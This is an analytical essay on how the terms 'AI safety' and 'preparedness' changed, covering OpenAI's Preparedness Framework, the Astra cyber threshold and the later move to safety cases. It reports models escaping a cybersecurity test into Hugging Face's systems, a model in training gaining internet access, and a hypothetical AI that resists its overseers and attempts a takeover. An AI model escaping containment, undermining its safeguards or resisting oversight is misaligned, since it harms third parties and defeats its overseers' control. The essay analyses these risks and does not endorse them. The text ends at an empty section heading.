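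Anthony Aguirre, who ran the Future of Life Institute, recommended being precise and saying "deepfakes" when that was the worry. Albergotti compared AI safety to the American agency that protects workers from physical injury. He argued that the agency would do that job worse if it also had to prevent discrimination, retrain people who lost their jobs and cut carbon emissions. He also feared that disputes over diversity would spread to work on biological weapons, which had few political opponents. Google had just been ridiculed because its Gemini model drew America's founding fathers as Black, and one person at a meeting of the White House's advisers worried that conservatives would come to see AI safety as "woke AI". In 2025, both governments dropped "safety" from their institutes' names, although that alone does not show that the term's broad meaning was the reason.

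Nelson replied that the broad meaning was the original one. She said that academics and companies' trust and safety teams had always used it, and that the British institute was trying to narrow safety to technical problems with future systems. The American government, in her account, had kept the broad meaning, which included teenagers' mental health, fraud against the elderly and the surveillance of workers.

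The history does not fully support Yudkowsky or Nelson. In early 2015, "AI safety researchers" could mean the few people who worried about superintelligence, which supports Yudkowsky. A year later, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* extended the term to accidents such as a robot knocking over a vase but left out fairness and privacy, which does not fit Nelson's "always". Her contrast with Britain is also too sharp, because the British text mentions bias and discrimination. Yudkowsky offered only a guess about motive. If David Krueger is right, people worried about extinction had themselves widened the term around 2015 to make their concern respectable.

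His practical point holds regardless of the motive. An official who reads that an institute spends ten million dollars on "AI safety" can't tell from that figure how much goes to preventing extinction.

### Concept creep

Fearnley and Habli (2025) describe the same widening without judging whether it was good. They borrow the idea of concept creep from the psychologist Nick Haslam, whose examples include bullying. In the 1970s, researchers used that word for aggression among children that was deliberate, repeated and directed at someone weaker. Later they included single or unintended acts, and acts against people of equal power. Haslam calls this move down to milder cases vertical creep. The word also spread horizontally to new kinds of case, such as shunning, cruelty online and the conduct of adults at work.

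Fearnley and Habli measure any change in the meaning of "safety" against the safety engineers' definition, which covers harm to health, property and the environment. They use this definition because practitioners broadly agree on it, it guides real engineering, and many researchers regard AI safety as an extension of safety science.

They find that "AI safety" has crept horizontally, to new kinds of harm, in two directions: towards injustice, including biased decisions and damage to democracy, and towards extinction and the permanent loss of human control. The term has also crept vertically, to less severe harms. Engineers traditionally counted severe psychological injury, such as trauma, as a safety concern, but researchers now propose to test chatbots for their effect on users' "emotional wellbeing".

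Fearnley and Habli attribute much of this to the technology. A nuclear plant's control system does one job in one place, whereas a chatbot can adapt its output to millions of people, some of them lonely or ill. It can therefore do kinds of harm that older machines could not.

They see two benefits: risk assessors who look for more kinds of harm may notice how one leads to another, and developers may write better safety cases. A safety case, a method the British nuclear industry invented more than sixty years ago, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. If "safe" can mean many things, a developer has to state which harms the argument covers and whom it protects. The second benefit is less certain, because a vague word also lets a developer avoid being specific.

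Using "AI safety" broadly causes quarrels within the field, and the term may cover so much that it is no longer a useful guide. Some researchers on reliable engineering resent the association with effective altruism, while others resent the addition of social justice. A loose meaning also makes it easier for a company to present a general improvement in its model as an improvement in safety, a practice called "safetywashing".

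Fearnley and Habli's account works better as a map of meanings than as a history. Extinction is a late addition to the concerns of safety engineering, but it was a concern within AI almost from the beginning. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) that the focus on catastrophe is as old as the phrase "AI safety". It is also debatable whether extinction is a new kind of harm, since safety engineering already covers harm to human health. Fearnley and Habli call it new because people who fear machines that could kill everyone also fear losing their freedom to shape the future, which traditional safety measures such as blade guards were not meant to protect.

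### A definition by harm

The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini propose that people should use "AI safety" to mean all and only research "aimed at preventing or reducing harms from AI systems' development and deployment". Under this definition, the size of the harm and the method of the research make no difference.

They compare this definition with two narrower ones. The first limits AI safety to catastrophes caused by future systems, and the second treats it as a branch of safety engineering. In their view, a good definition should explain why the field's typical projects belong together and help people reduce harm.

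On the first test, they argue that most technical safety research has no special connection to catastrophe. Scientists who study a model's inner workings use the same tools whatever they fear it might do. A language model produces hate speech and bomb-making instructions for the same reason: its training text contained both. The engineering definition fails differently, because it leaves out both philosophical work on whether intelligent machines would seek power and proposals to license them.

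For the second test, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities, each organised around one of the definitions. The community that follows their definition funds whatever project promises to reduce harm most, and governments consult whoever knows most about reducing harm. The other two sometimes pass over a better project because it concerns a present harm or does not use engineering methods. Harding and Kirk-Giannini conclude that their definition would do the most good.

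Someone who fears extinction may object that work on catastrophes would then lose its priority. They reply that it would lose only its automatic priority and would still come first if it were the best way to reduce harm, though they suspect it isn't.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini's comparison favours their definition from the start, because they assume that the broad community judges projects on merit. A real community would also have fashions, wealthy donors and political pressures. A field with a broad aim can still have separate specialities, as medicine has cardiology. Harding and Kirk-Giannini oppose a separate discipline for existential risk under any name, and that needs a stronger argument than the point that all harms matter. Their best argument is the practical one that if "AI safety experts" means people who study catastrophe, officials who ask for such experts will not hear from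 anyone who understands discrimination.

### Three cases

The difference between the definitions is easiest to see in particular cases.

| Case | Traditional safety engineering | Catastrophes only | Harding and Kirk-Giannini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring software that marks down women | No, since nobody's health or property suffers directly | No | Yes |
| A chatbot that worsens a user's distress | Only if the injury is severe | No | Yes |
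| A model that helps someone make a weapon | Yes for the harm, though a deliberate attack is usually a matter for security | Yes, if many people could die | Yes |

For Harding and Kirk-Giannini, research that finds and reduces bias in hiring software clearly counts as AI safety. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, went further in 2023 and listed discriminatory hiring programs as accidents, alongside crashes of self-driving cars. But a rejected applicant who wants an explanation and compensation is asking for accountability, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini say aims primarily at justice for those harmed. They also say that questions about legitimate power do not fit naturally into the language of harm. Much of what AI ethicists had demanded since 2016 therefore falls outside AI safety, even on this very broad definition. That is a sensible limit for a definition, but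 it means that a government with only an AI safety institute leaves questions of accountability and legitimate power to others.

In the chatbot case, it is unclear what counts as "harm". A user might write late at night that life is pointless, and the chatbot might agree. Hardly anyone would deny that harm occurred if the user then attempted suicide, but opinions would differ if the user only slept badly, and the definition has no threshold to settle the matter. The EU's AI Act bans some manipulative systems that cause psychological harm, but Fearnley and Habli note that it does not define such harm precisely.

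The disagreement here is about the cause of the harm, since everyone agrees that a weapon is dangerous. *Concrete Problems* dealt with accidents, which excludes a model that gives a terrorist the instructions he requests, because that model is working as its user intends. Harding and Kirk-Giannini ignore intent, so they can easily include the case. Removing harmful passages from the training text might help with both this model and one that produces hate speech. But testing for weapons knowledge is quite different from auditing hiring software. An auditor needs applicants' data and should publish the results, whereas a team that tests for weapons knowledge needs biologists and has good reason to keep some results secret.

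Policymakers also defined AI safety differently. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) points out that the White House's 2022 Blueprint discussed discrimination and bias under the heading of safe and effective systems. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, used a narrower sense of safety, focusing on disasters such as mass deaths from a chemical or biological weapon, or cyberattacks costing at least $500 million. It would not have covered discriminatory hiring software, which would have been unsafe under the Blueprint.

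Harding and Kirk-Giannini also conclude that companies should not keep separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. Google had already made a similar change. Its Responsible Innovation team had checked new projects against the company's AI principles. Albergotti reports that in early 2024 a spokesman told *Wired* that 90 percent of the team had moved to Trust and Safety. Trust and safety teams mostly deal with abuse of a company's products, such as fraud and hateful content. The move may have brought the ethicists closer to people who could stop a bad product, or it may have put them under managers whose job was narrower. The 90 percent figure is not enough to tell which, because it does not show whether the reviewers could still object to a launch.

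## Preparedness as company policy, 2023 to 2026

While others argued over the meaning of "safety", OpenAI chose the word "preparedness" for part of its own work. In October 2023, days before the Bletchley summit, it announced a Preparedness team led by Aleksander Mądry, a computer scientist on leave from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. OpenAI wanted the team to find out how dangerous its frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) could be if misused, what a thief could do with a stolen one, and how to detect dangerous abilities as they developed.

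The older names stayed in use. In *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI*, Mądry (2023) told a forum of US senators that preparedness was "just one piece of our overall approach to safety and alignment", which also covered bias, false answers and misuse. OpenAI reserved "preparedness" for catastrophes. It made this division a few months before Yudkowsky asked for a similar one, a separate name for work on preventing extinction, but OpenAI's category included catastrophes well short of extinction.

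### From scenarios to measurements

Mądry told the senators that he wanted to move the discussion of catastrophic risk "beyond hypothetical scenarios to measurements and data-driven predictions". Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023) quotes him as saying, "We really need to have science." This was a new use of "preparedness". Emergency planners had used it for events whose probability nobody could calculate, and had rehearsed those events with invented scenarios.

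Measurements can replace only part of a scenario. Testers can find out whether biology students write better instructions for growing a dangerous microbe with a model's help than with a search engine alone. The test does not measure how many people want to make a weapon, how many of them would succeed in a laboratory, or how soon doctors would notice an outbreak, so somebody still has to imagine how an ability might lead to a disaster.

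OpenAI also held a public contest for ideas about catastrophic misuse of AI, offering ten winners $25,000 each in credits for its software. Hundreds of people entered. One winner described how to set off a financial crisis in a strategically important country, and another how to interfere with patients' doses of medicine. About 70 percent of the entrants stressed persuasion, such as political influence or drawing people into extremism online.

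### The rules of December 2023

The team's founding announcement had promised a "Risk-Informed Development Policy", which OpenAI published on 18 December as the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). The framework defines a catastrophic risk as one that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, or severely harm or kill many people. This definition covers human extinction, but also a cyberattack that ruins a national economy without killing anyone.

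OpenAI tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It rated each as low, medium, high or critical. Two of the scales looked roughly like this:

| Level | Weapons | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Low | The model is no more useful than textbooks and search engines | It takes single steps on explicit instruction |
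| Medium | It helps existing experts make a known weapon | It carries out chains of actions and acquires resources, such as rented computers |
| High | It helps people with basic training make a known weapon, or an expert devise a new one | It does open-ended research that is a significant step towards improving itself |
| Critical | It helps anyone make a known weapon, or an expert devise a highly dangerous new one | It can survive and copy itself without help, escape the company's security, or do AI research entirely alone |

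The procedure had four steps.

1. The Preparedness team tests a version of the model without safeguards, trained or prompted to be as dangerous as possible.
2. It repeats the tests with the safeguards in place.
3. A Safety Advisory Group, drawn from across the company, reviews the evidence and recommends what to do.
4. OpenAI's leadership decides, and the board of directors can reverse the decision.

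If a model scored high before safeguards, OpenAI had to protect it more tightly against theft. OpenAI could release a model only if its score with safeguards was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that score was high or lower. If the score was critical, OpenAI could still work on making the model safer.

Suppose the first round of tests shows that a model can guide a first-year biology student through making a known weapon, so its risk is scored high. OpenAI then trains the model to refuse such requests, and expert testers fail to get round the refusals. If the score falls to medium, OpenAI is allowed to release the model, although it still contains the dangerous knowledge and the lower score is only as reliable as the testers' attempts to break the safeguards.

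OpenAI planned to repeat the tests whenever a model's effective computing power more than doubled. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* preferred this to the wider interval in rival developer Anthropic's policy, because one ability had emerged fully over a fivefold increase. It also praised the yearly "safety drills", a form of preparedness in the emergency planner's sense, in which staff would rehearse a fast-moving emergency.

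OpenAI was candid about the document's weak points. It called the levels "speculative" and expected to revise them. It described a pause in development as a last resort and said the advisory group could not block a decision by leadership. Outside auditors would check the results, but the advisory group would decide how often, though leadership or the board could also request an audit. This was a modest start by Wagner's test for ethical initiatives, which requires independent outside oversight.

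### What changed in April 2025

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) raised the bar for what the company would track. "Severe harm" now meant that thousands of people would die or suffer grave injuries, or that the economy would lose hundreds of billions of dollars. A capability also had to create a risk that met five criteria:

- There is a plausible route from the capability to the harm.
- Tests can measure the capability.
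- The harm would be severe.
- Nobody could bring it about in the same way with the tools of 2021.
- It would be felt at once, or nobody could feasibly put it right.

Persuasion did not meet these criteria. OpenAI argued that the problem needed solutions across society, and chose to handle it through its rules for users and its investigations of misuse. A gradual loss of trust in elections is hard to fit under the last criterion. However, most entrants in OpenAI's contest had named persuasion as a key threat.

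OpenAI made nuclear and radiological weapons a "research category", because nobody can fully study them without access to classified information. It also split up the autonomy category. It kept tracking AI self-improvement, but moved a model's ability to act alone for long periods, resist shutdown or undermine its safeguards into research categories. OpenAI thought nobody yet understood these dangers well enough to track them rigorously. Mądry's preference for measurement had begun to affect what counted as a harm, since dangers that testers could not measure reliably received less formal protection.

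Two thresholds, High and Critical, replaced the four levels. A model at High would significantly increase an existing danger, and OpenAI had to have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at Critical would create a new kind of danger, so OpenAI had to have adequate safeguards during development as well. OpenAI had not yet written the standards for Critical, and until it did, it was to "halt further development" of any model that reached that threshold.

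OpenAI also dropped the requirement that safeguards bring a score down to medium. The advisory group would now judge whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, using a written report on how each one works and how well. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented this as a stronger requirement. The new version demands more explanation, but it also leaves more to the group's judgement.

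The most disputable addition allowed OpenAI to relax its safeguards if another developer released a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm the facts, find that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. Its safeguards would still have to be stronger than the competitor's.

A reasonable argument for such a clause is that if anyone can already get weapons advice from a rival's model, a strict refusal by OpenAI's model protects fewer people and still inconveniences honest researchers. But the clause gives the least careful developer some influence over everyone else's standards. It is also somewhat at odds with the comparison with 2021. That fixed date stops OpenAI from calling each new model harmless because it is only slightly more helpful than the last, but the clause lets the point of comparison move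 with competitors' models.

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how it was meeting new legal requirements in California and the European Union. The risks it covers include loss of control and "harmful manipulation", which brought persuasion back into OpenAI's policy. OpenAI called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of the new document, but the regulators' list of harms was longer than the company's own.

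### One kind of policy under several names

Other companies published documents like OpenAI's under different names. Anthropic had published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The British government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* used another name, "responsible capability scaling", for a practice that would let companies "prepare for potential future, more dangerous AI risks before they occur".

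METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compared companies' safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The shared elements include conditions for halting development, tests that try to bring out a model's full ability, and some form of oversight. METR notes that each policy takes its own approach.

Some of the differences between the policies match their names. "Scaling" means making models larger and more capable, so "responsible scaling" implies that a company might have to stop. In its first policy, Anthropic tied each increase in ability to a set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level after the biosafety levels of laboratories, and promised to pause if the safeguards were not ready. "Preparedness" suggests forecasts and drills, and the first version of OpenAI's policy included both. "Frontier safety" indicates only which models the policy covers.

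Other differences between the policies don't match what their names suggest. OpenAI's preparedness policy also had a rule for stopping. Anthropic kept the words "responsible scaling" when it rewrote its policy in February 2026, but dropped its promise to stop on its own whenever its safeguards fell behind. It argued that a pause by one careful company would do little good if others carried on. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, five months after OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own.

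The companies mostly agreed on the four questions. They saw the harm as death or damage on a very large scale, caused by an ability that a malicious user or the model itself might misuse. They held that people can control a single model if they test it early and restrict it, and their remedy was to require safeguards once a model reached a set threshold. Under all three policies, a company might have to wait before it builds or releases a model, but none gives the public a say in whether the company should build it at all.

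### Astra at the Critical threshold

Astra was the first OpenAI model to test the Critical rules. There had been signs that such a model was coming. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reported that the scores of OpenAI's models on a set of hacking exercises rose from 27 to 76 percent between August and November 2025, and that the company warned its next models might reach High. Several of them did, including GPT-5.6 Sol.

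On the evening of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded from several days of tests and from experts' assessments that Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published the next day, stated that the company "cannot rule out" this level. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack given only a goal.

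OpenAI acted on the possibility that Astra had crossed the threshold, without waiting for a finding that it had. Anthropic had reasoned the same way in May 2025, when it applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. This is sensible when tests are imprecise, because a company that waits for proof may not get it until someone uses the model in an attack.

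OpenAI moved work on Astra into more isolated environments, extended its monitoring, and paused any internal activity that did not meet the new security requirements. It also planned tests by government agencies and outside safety organisations. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required this slowdown.

The framework's wording was stronger, calling for a halt until OpenAI had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) shows that some training and testing of Astra was under way on 18 August, while a significant number of tasks remained paused. OpenAI could reply that its finding was preliminary and that the work in progress met the requirements it had just written. In that case, OpenAI had set the standard, judged its own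 compliance and decided what could continue within twelve days.

OpenAI had also expected to revise the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but on 18 August it had not yet done so. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) described the revision as a rewrite of the whole rulebook, whereas OpenAI said its approach "builds on and extends beyond" the existing one. Astra was on the market by 11 September, according to Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026).

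The 2023 framework describes a hypothetical case much like this one, in which the Preparedness team works out that a model still in training will reach "critical" in cybersecurity within six months. The company stops training until it has safeguards, and asks outside auditors to confirm that they work. With Astra, OpenAI announced the possibility the morning after recognising it, and released a model to customers about a month later. The thresholds produced a warning before release, but not early enough for the company to prepare rather than improvise.

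### Will it arrive, will anyone notice, and will the safeguards be ready?

This kind of policy assumes that dangerous capabilities will arrive, that the developer will notice them in time, and that safeguards can be ready when those capabilities arrive. The events of 2026 are relevant to all three assumptions.

Dangerous cyber capabilities arrived much as OpenAI had forecast. But an AI company, unlike an emergency planner preparing for a hurricane, builds what it forecasts. When OpenAI predicted that its next models would be better at hacking, it was also describing its plans. If one company had held back, others might soon have built such models anyway, and OpenAI's clause on competitors reflects that worry. Even so, Siddiqui reports that at a staff meeting in September 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed a voluntary pause that rival companies would join. Agreement looked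 difficult, but discussing a pause makes sense only if companies have some choice about the pace of development.

The record on noticing danger is worse. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of an internal cybersecurity test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts other people's AI models. Astra was not involved. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), the model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, similar in size to GPT-5.6 Sol. Size is only a rough guide to ability, but the comparison suggests that a model can do serious harm well before anyone would call it Critical.

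OpenAI had seen warnings before the Hugging Face breach. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) traces the missed chances to late May, when an internal team observed some of the activity. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company let the evaluation run. A security tool raised an alert on 27 June, and *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that the staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI began to handle the matter as a security incident on 5 July. Staff had the information and misjudged it, so more sensitive instruments alone would not have prevented the breach.

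The incident also exposed a gap in the thresholds, which were mainly for deciding whether a model was safe to release. This model caused harm during a test, so testing for dangerous abilities had itself become dangerous. In October, the British government's AI Security Institute wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that progress had outpaced several ways of managing risk, "especially with risks now emerging earlier, during AI development itself".

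OpenAI acknowledged in August that its monitoring had not covered every training run and test in which models used tools. It had concentrated on the runs it considered riskiest. It now required monitoring of all training and evaluations involving tools for models at least as capable as Sol. It estimated that monitoring would take about 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models, which may help explain why it had not monitored all of them before.

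The new arrangements were soon tested when, on 20 September, a model in training gained limited access to the internet. A month earlier, OpenAI had told staff to pause any activity that set off its most serious alerts unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. According to OpenAI's report, as cited by 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system detected the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began to review it three minutes later, and the work stopped after two and a half hours. The headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* adds that the "kill switch failed".

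OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. It has since built a central control that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Detection in minutes is a great improvement on the weeks it took in early summer. It is less encouraging that each safeguard became adequate only after an incident had shown that the previous one was inadequate.

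Like the officials Lakoff described after Hurricane Katrina, OpenAI responded largely with more preparedness, strengthening isolation and widening monitoring. But it went beyond asking for a better plan by also pausing a good deal of work and keeping its largest planned training run on hold.

### Security incident or misalignment?

OpenAI changed its description of the July incident as it learned more. According to *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company at first saw the incident "primarily as a security issue" because someone's systems had been broken into. It later attributed the break-in to models that used misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

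If the problem is misalignment rather than only security, engineers have to do more than close the gaps through which the models passed. They also have to ask why the models tried to get through, and whether other models will try something else. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists "difficult tasks without a safe exit" among the topics it examines in explaining the incident. That points to how the company sets and rewards tasks, which security fixes will not change.

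The Preparedness Framework of 2025 had warned of part of this. It said that a model able to hack and to act alone for long periods might get past the barriers and monitors that OpenAI relied on to control every other risk. But it listed "undermining safeguards" only as a research category. The framework mainly measured models' capabilities, although their tendencies mattered just as much in July.

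### In the company's defence

Jackson and Ford concluded that everyone responsible for frontier AI, including the companies, was "completely unprepared". OpenAI deserves more credit than that. OpenAI (2026) announced the incident on 21 July, brought in the security firm CrowdStrike, and worked with the research groups METR and Redwood Research on an outside assessment of how the models had behaved. A committee of its board oversaw the review. Much of the evidence against the company comes from reports it commissioned or published itself.

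The framework also made OpenAI's conduct easier to judge. The company had written in 2025 what it would do at the Critical capability level, so outsiders could check whether its actions in August 2026 matched that commitment.

OpenAI has also asked governments to impose rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called on Congress for "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation". Such rules would also bind OpenAI's rivals, so the request may serve the company's interests. They would also remove the main excuse for relaxing safeguards when a competitor does. Lehane's phrase combines "capability-based", the method of the Preparedness Framework, with the older word "safety".

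These points do not make the process independent. OpenAI chose the thresholds, ran most of the tests and decided when to resume, all while under commercial pressure. In September it was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, Siddiqui reports.

### Whether the team still existed

The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and distributed the team's work among existing teams. In *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026), an OpenAI spokesperson denied this: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

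In both accounts, separate people are in charge of separate dangers, but the accounts differ on whether those people still form a team. Constantin argued that no single team now had the whole picture, while OpenAI's answer implies that Jain has it.

How a company divides this work among teams matters more than what it calls the work. A biology specialist may judge a model's biological risks better than a general team would, but a general team is more likely to notice a danger that falls outside every specialist's field. For example, a model that breaks out of a hacking test because its task is too hard presents a problem somewhere between cybersecurity and alignment. In 2023 OpenAI gave its Preparedness team the task of noticing such dangers, under the heading of "unknown unknowns".

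### From thresholds to safety cases

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI used a term from safety engineering in the title of *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It argued that a company should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training. Ideally, these would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments that the nuclear industry has long used. OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" and doubted that safety cases for AI could yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors. Google DeepMind's framework had provided for safety-case reviews a year earlier.

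A safety case puts the burden of proof on the company, which must show that a model is acceptably safe before it continues. Under a threshold, the company may continue until a test shows that the model is dangerous, so a model tends to get through if the tests are poor. A strict reviewer should reject a safety case that relies on the same tests.

Safety cases are hard to transfer to AI. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) says that a safety case covers a system "in a given context". An engineer can describe the context of a rotating blade in a sentence, but OpenAI wants an argument about a training run before anyone knows what the resulting model will be able to do.

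Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, describes how engineers first draw a boundary around a system, with the parts they control inside and its surroundings outside. They then specify the conditions in which it will work, and usually consider only its intended use. Long doubts that these methods will apply to highly capable AI until researchers answer some basic scientific questions about it. The Hugging Face incident illustrates the difficulty, because the models crossed the boundary that the engineers had drawn around their test.

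Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues against requiring outside auditors to accept a company's safety case before it deploys a model. He compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver thinks. He adds that a thief could steal a dangerous model, or the recipe for one, even if the company never deploys it. Because nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, he expects commercial pressure to turn safety cases into a formality. He wants governments to restrict the use of AI in AI research now and seek an international ban until there is a science of building powerful AI safely. He acknowledges that safety cases might also cause overly long pauses that let an adversary get ahead.

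On 18 November, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI proposed different safeguards for research, use by its own staff and public release, with a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. Westover's point about braking late applies less to this proposal, which covers training as well as release. His point about evidence is harder to answer. As 日本時事新聞 reports, the company may stop training if the evidence falls short. But it also accepts that, given the current state of research, it cannot rely on alignment alone to prevent harm. Its case for continuing to train such models therefore rests mainly on containment, which failed in July and again in September, and on monitoring, which had been working properly for only a few months.

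## Preparedness as a task for society, 2024 to 2026

A company that contains its own model doesn't protect people from a similar model that someone else builds. From 2024, some researchers and officials used "preparedness" more broadly, along with "adaptation" and "resilience", for what governments, businesses and the public should do about AI that no single developer can contain.

### Avoid, defend, remedy

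*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) starts from the falling cost of training AI models. By one estimate, OpenAI needed at least $4.6 million of computing to train GPT-3 in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. A government can monitor a handful of laboratories, but as costs fall it would have to monitor small firms and eventually private citizens, which Bernardi and colleagues consider both impractical and undesirable.

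Safeguards inside the models do not close the gap. Some developers leave them out, and a small team can cheaply remove them if it has the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that are needed to run it. Weights can also leak, as those of Meta's Llama did online a week after the company offered the model to researchers. Even a safeguard that works can limit legitimate uses, since a model that knows nothing about viruses is less useful to medical students as well as to terrorists.

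Bernardi and colleagues therefore want a second kind of measure. Limits on capability affect which AI systems exist and who can use them. Adaptation takes the systems and their spread as given and reduces the harm that follows. Climate policy has the same division, between cutting emissions and adjusting to the warming that happens anyway. (The OECD estimates that 27 percent of climate finance goes on adjusting.)

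In their scheme, harm takes five steps: someone develops an ability, it spreads, someone uses it, a first harm occurs, and wider damage follows. Adaptation applies to the last three. Their running example is a criminal who uses an ordinary language model to write spear-phishing messages to a weapons manufacturer. These emails are meant to trick a particular employee into giving access to the company's computers.

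1. Avoidance makes the attempt harder or less attractive. The company keeps its employees' names and contact details out of reach, and the state makes punishment likely.
2. Defence assumes that the emails arrive. Employees have had training, software warns them about suspicious messages, and only a few people can open the most sensitive files, each needing a colleague's approval.
3. Remedy assumes that the criminal gets in and sells the designs to a foreign state. The company has mixed false documents with the real ones, and the government gives engineers with the relevant know-how reasons not to work for the buyer.

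None of these measures requires knowing which model wrote the emails or getting its developer to cooperate, which is the main appeal of adaptation when many developers are building models.

The scheme suits harms that come in stages and that people can partly undo. It works fairly well for election manipulation, where the last resort is to hold the vote again, as Germany and Malawi have done. Persuasion also became a matter for society's preparedness after OpenAI dropped it from its framework in 2025. The scheme works less well for Bernardi and colleagues' third example, in which companies, governments and armies leave more and more decisions to AI until nobody can effectively oversee them. The suggested remedy is for government agencies to remove harmful AI decision-makers from their posts, much as competition authorities overrule companies. But by then the agencies might depend on the same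 systems, and a system that resisted removal would be a different problem from a badly run company. Bernardi and colleagues offer the examples to prompt ideas and do not vouch for the individual measures.

They call a society resilient if it can keep repeating a cycle of spotting a risk, choosing a response, carrying it out and measuring whether it worked. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses a broader list (identify, resist, absorb, recover, adapt) and calls such work necessary "particularly when prevention is difficult". *Singapore Consensus 2026*, the edition published that July, gives societal resilience its own part, alongside risk assessment, the development of trustworthy systems, and control.

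Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders for dangerous sequences, and hospitals can rebuild their computer systems from offline backups. Both measures are sensible, but there is little evidence so far on how well such defences work against harm from AI. Defences also depend on one another. After Hurricane Sandy struck New York in 2012, the airports resumed operations fairly quickly, but flights stayed late because road and rail delays kept airline staff from getting to work. Attackers can also use some defences, such as programs that find software flaws for engineers to repair.

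### Would Washington notice?

Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, asked whether the US government could detect an AI emergency and act in time. They worked through three scenarios:

- a company loses control of a model that is speeding up its AI research;
- a foreign state steals the weights of a powerful model;
- a company publishes a model's weights, and within months people find a cheap way round its safeguards and can use it to develop biological weapons.

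In the first scenario, the company's previous model made research two or three times as fast, and the new one makes it about ten times as fast. The safety team asks for a slower pace, but the managers refuse because a less careful competitor might catch up. Some employees want to warn the government but do not know whom to contact. Meanwhile, the model proposes improvements to its own controls that its overseers only partly understand. The scenario ends in an attempted takeover. Wasil and colleagues consider this ending quite unlikely and use the scenario mainly to find where a warning would fail to get through.

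They found weak points at three stages. The first is detection. President Biden's executive order of 2023 required developers to report the results of safety tests, but not dangerous abilities they noticed outside formal tests. (President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.) The second is escalation, which means getting the news to somebody with the authority to act. A junior official might not know where to send the report, and a senior one might not see why a model that is good at AI research threatens national security. The third is response. Officials had only recently begun to think about many of these risks, and FEMA's National Preparedness Report did not cover AI at all.

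Most of the proposed fixes come from other dangerous industries. Officials would regularly interview developers' staff, as inspectors do in aviation, and place resident inspectors in the companies, as in nuclear plants. The proposals also include a hotline with trained staff, an office for AI emergencies, written plans with agreed triggers, and drills. If the first scenario began, the government would have about 48 hours to halt the model's development, secure its weights, and bring the right experts together.

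For the other two scenarios, Wasil and colleagues focus mostly on prevention, because nobody can recall weights once they are out. They want better protection against theft and, for some models, either a ban on publishing the weights or a requirement to prove beforehand that publishing them is safe.

These findings come from reasoning about hypothetical cases, so they show where the arrangements looked weak in theory. The Hugging Face breach has since provided some real-world evidence for the point about escalation. If specialists inside OpenAI misjudged the early signs, a government official who heard about them second-hand would probably have done no better.

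### Drills and plans in 2026

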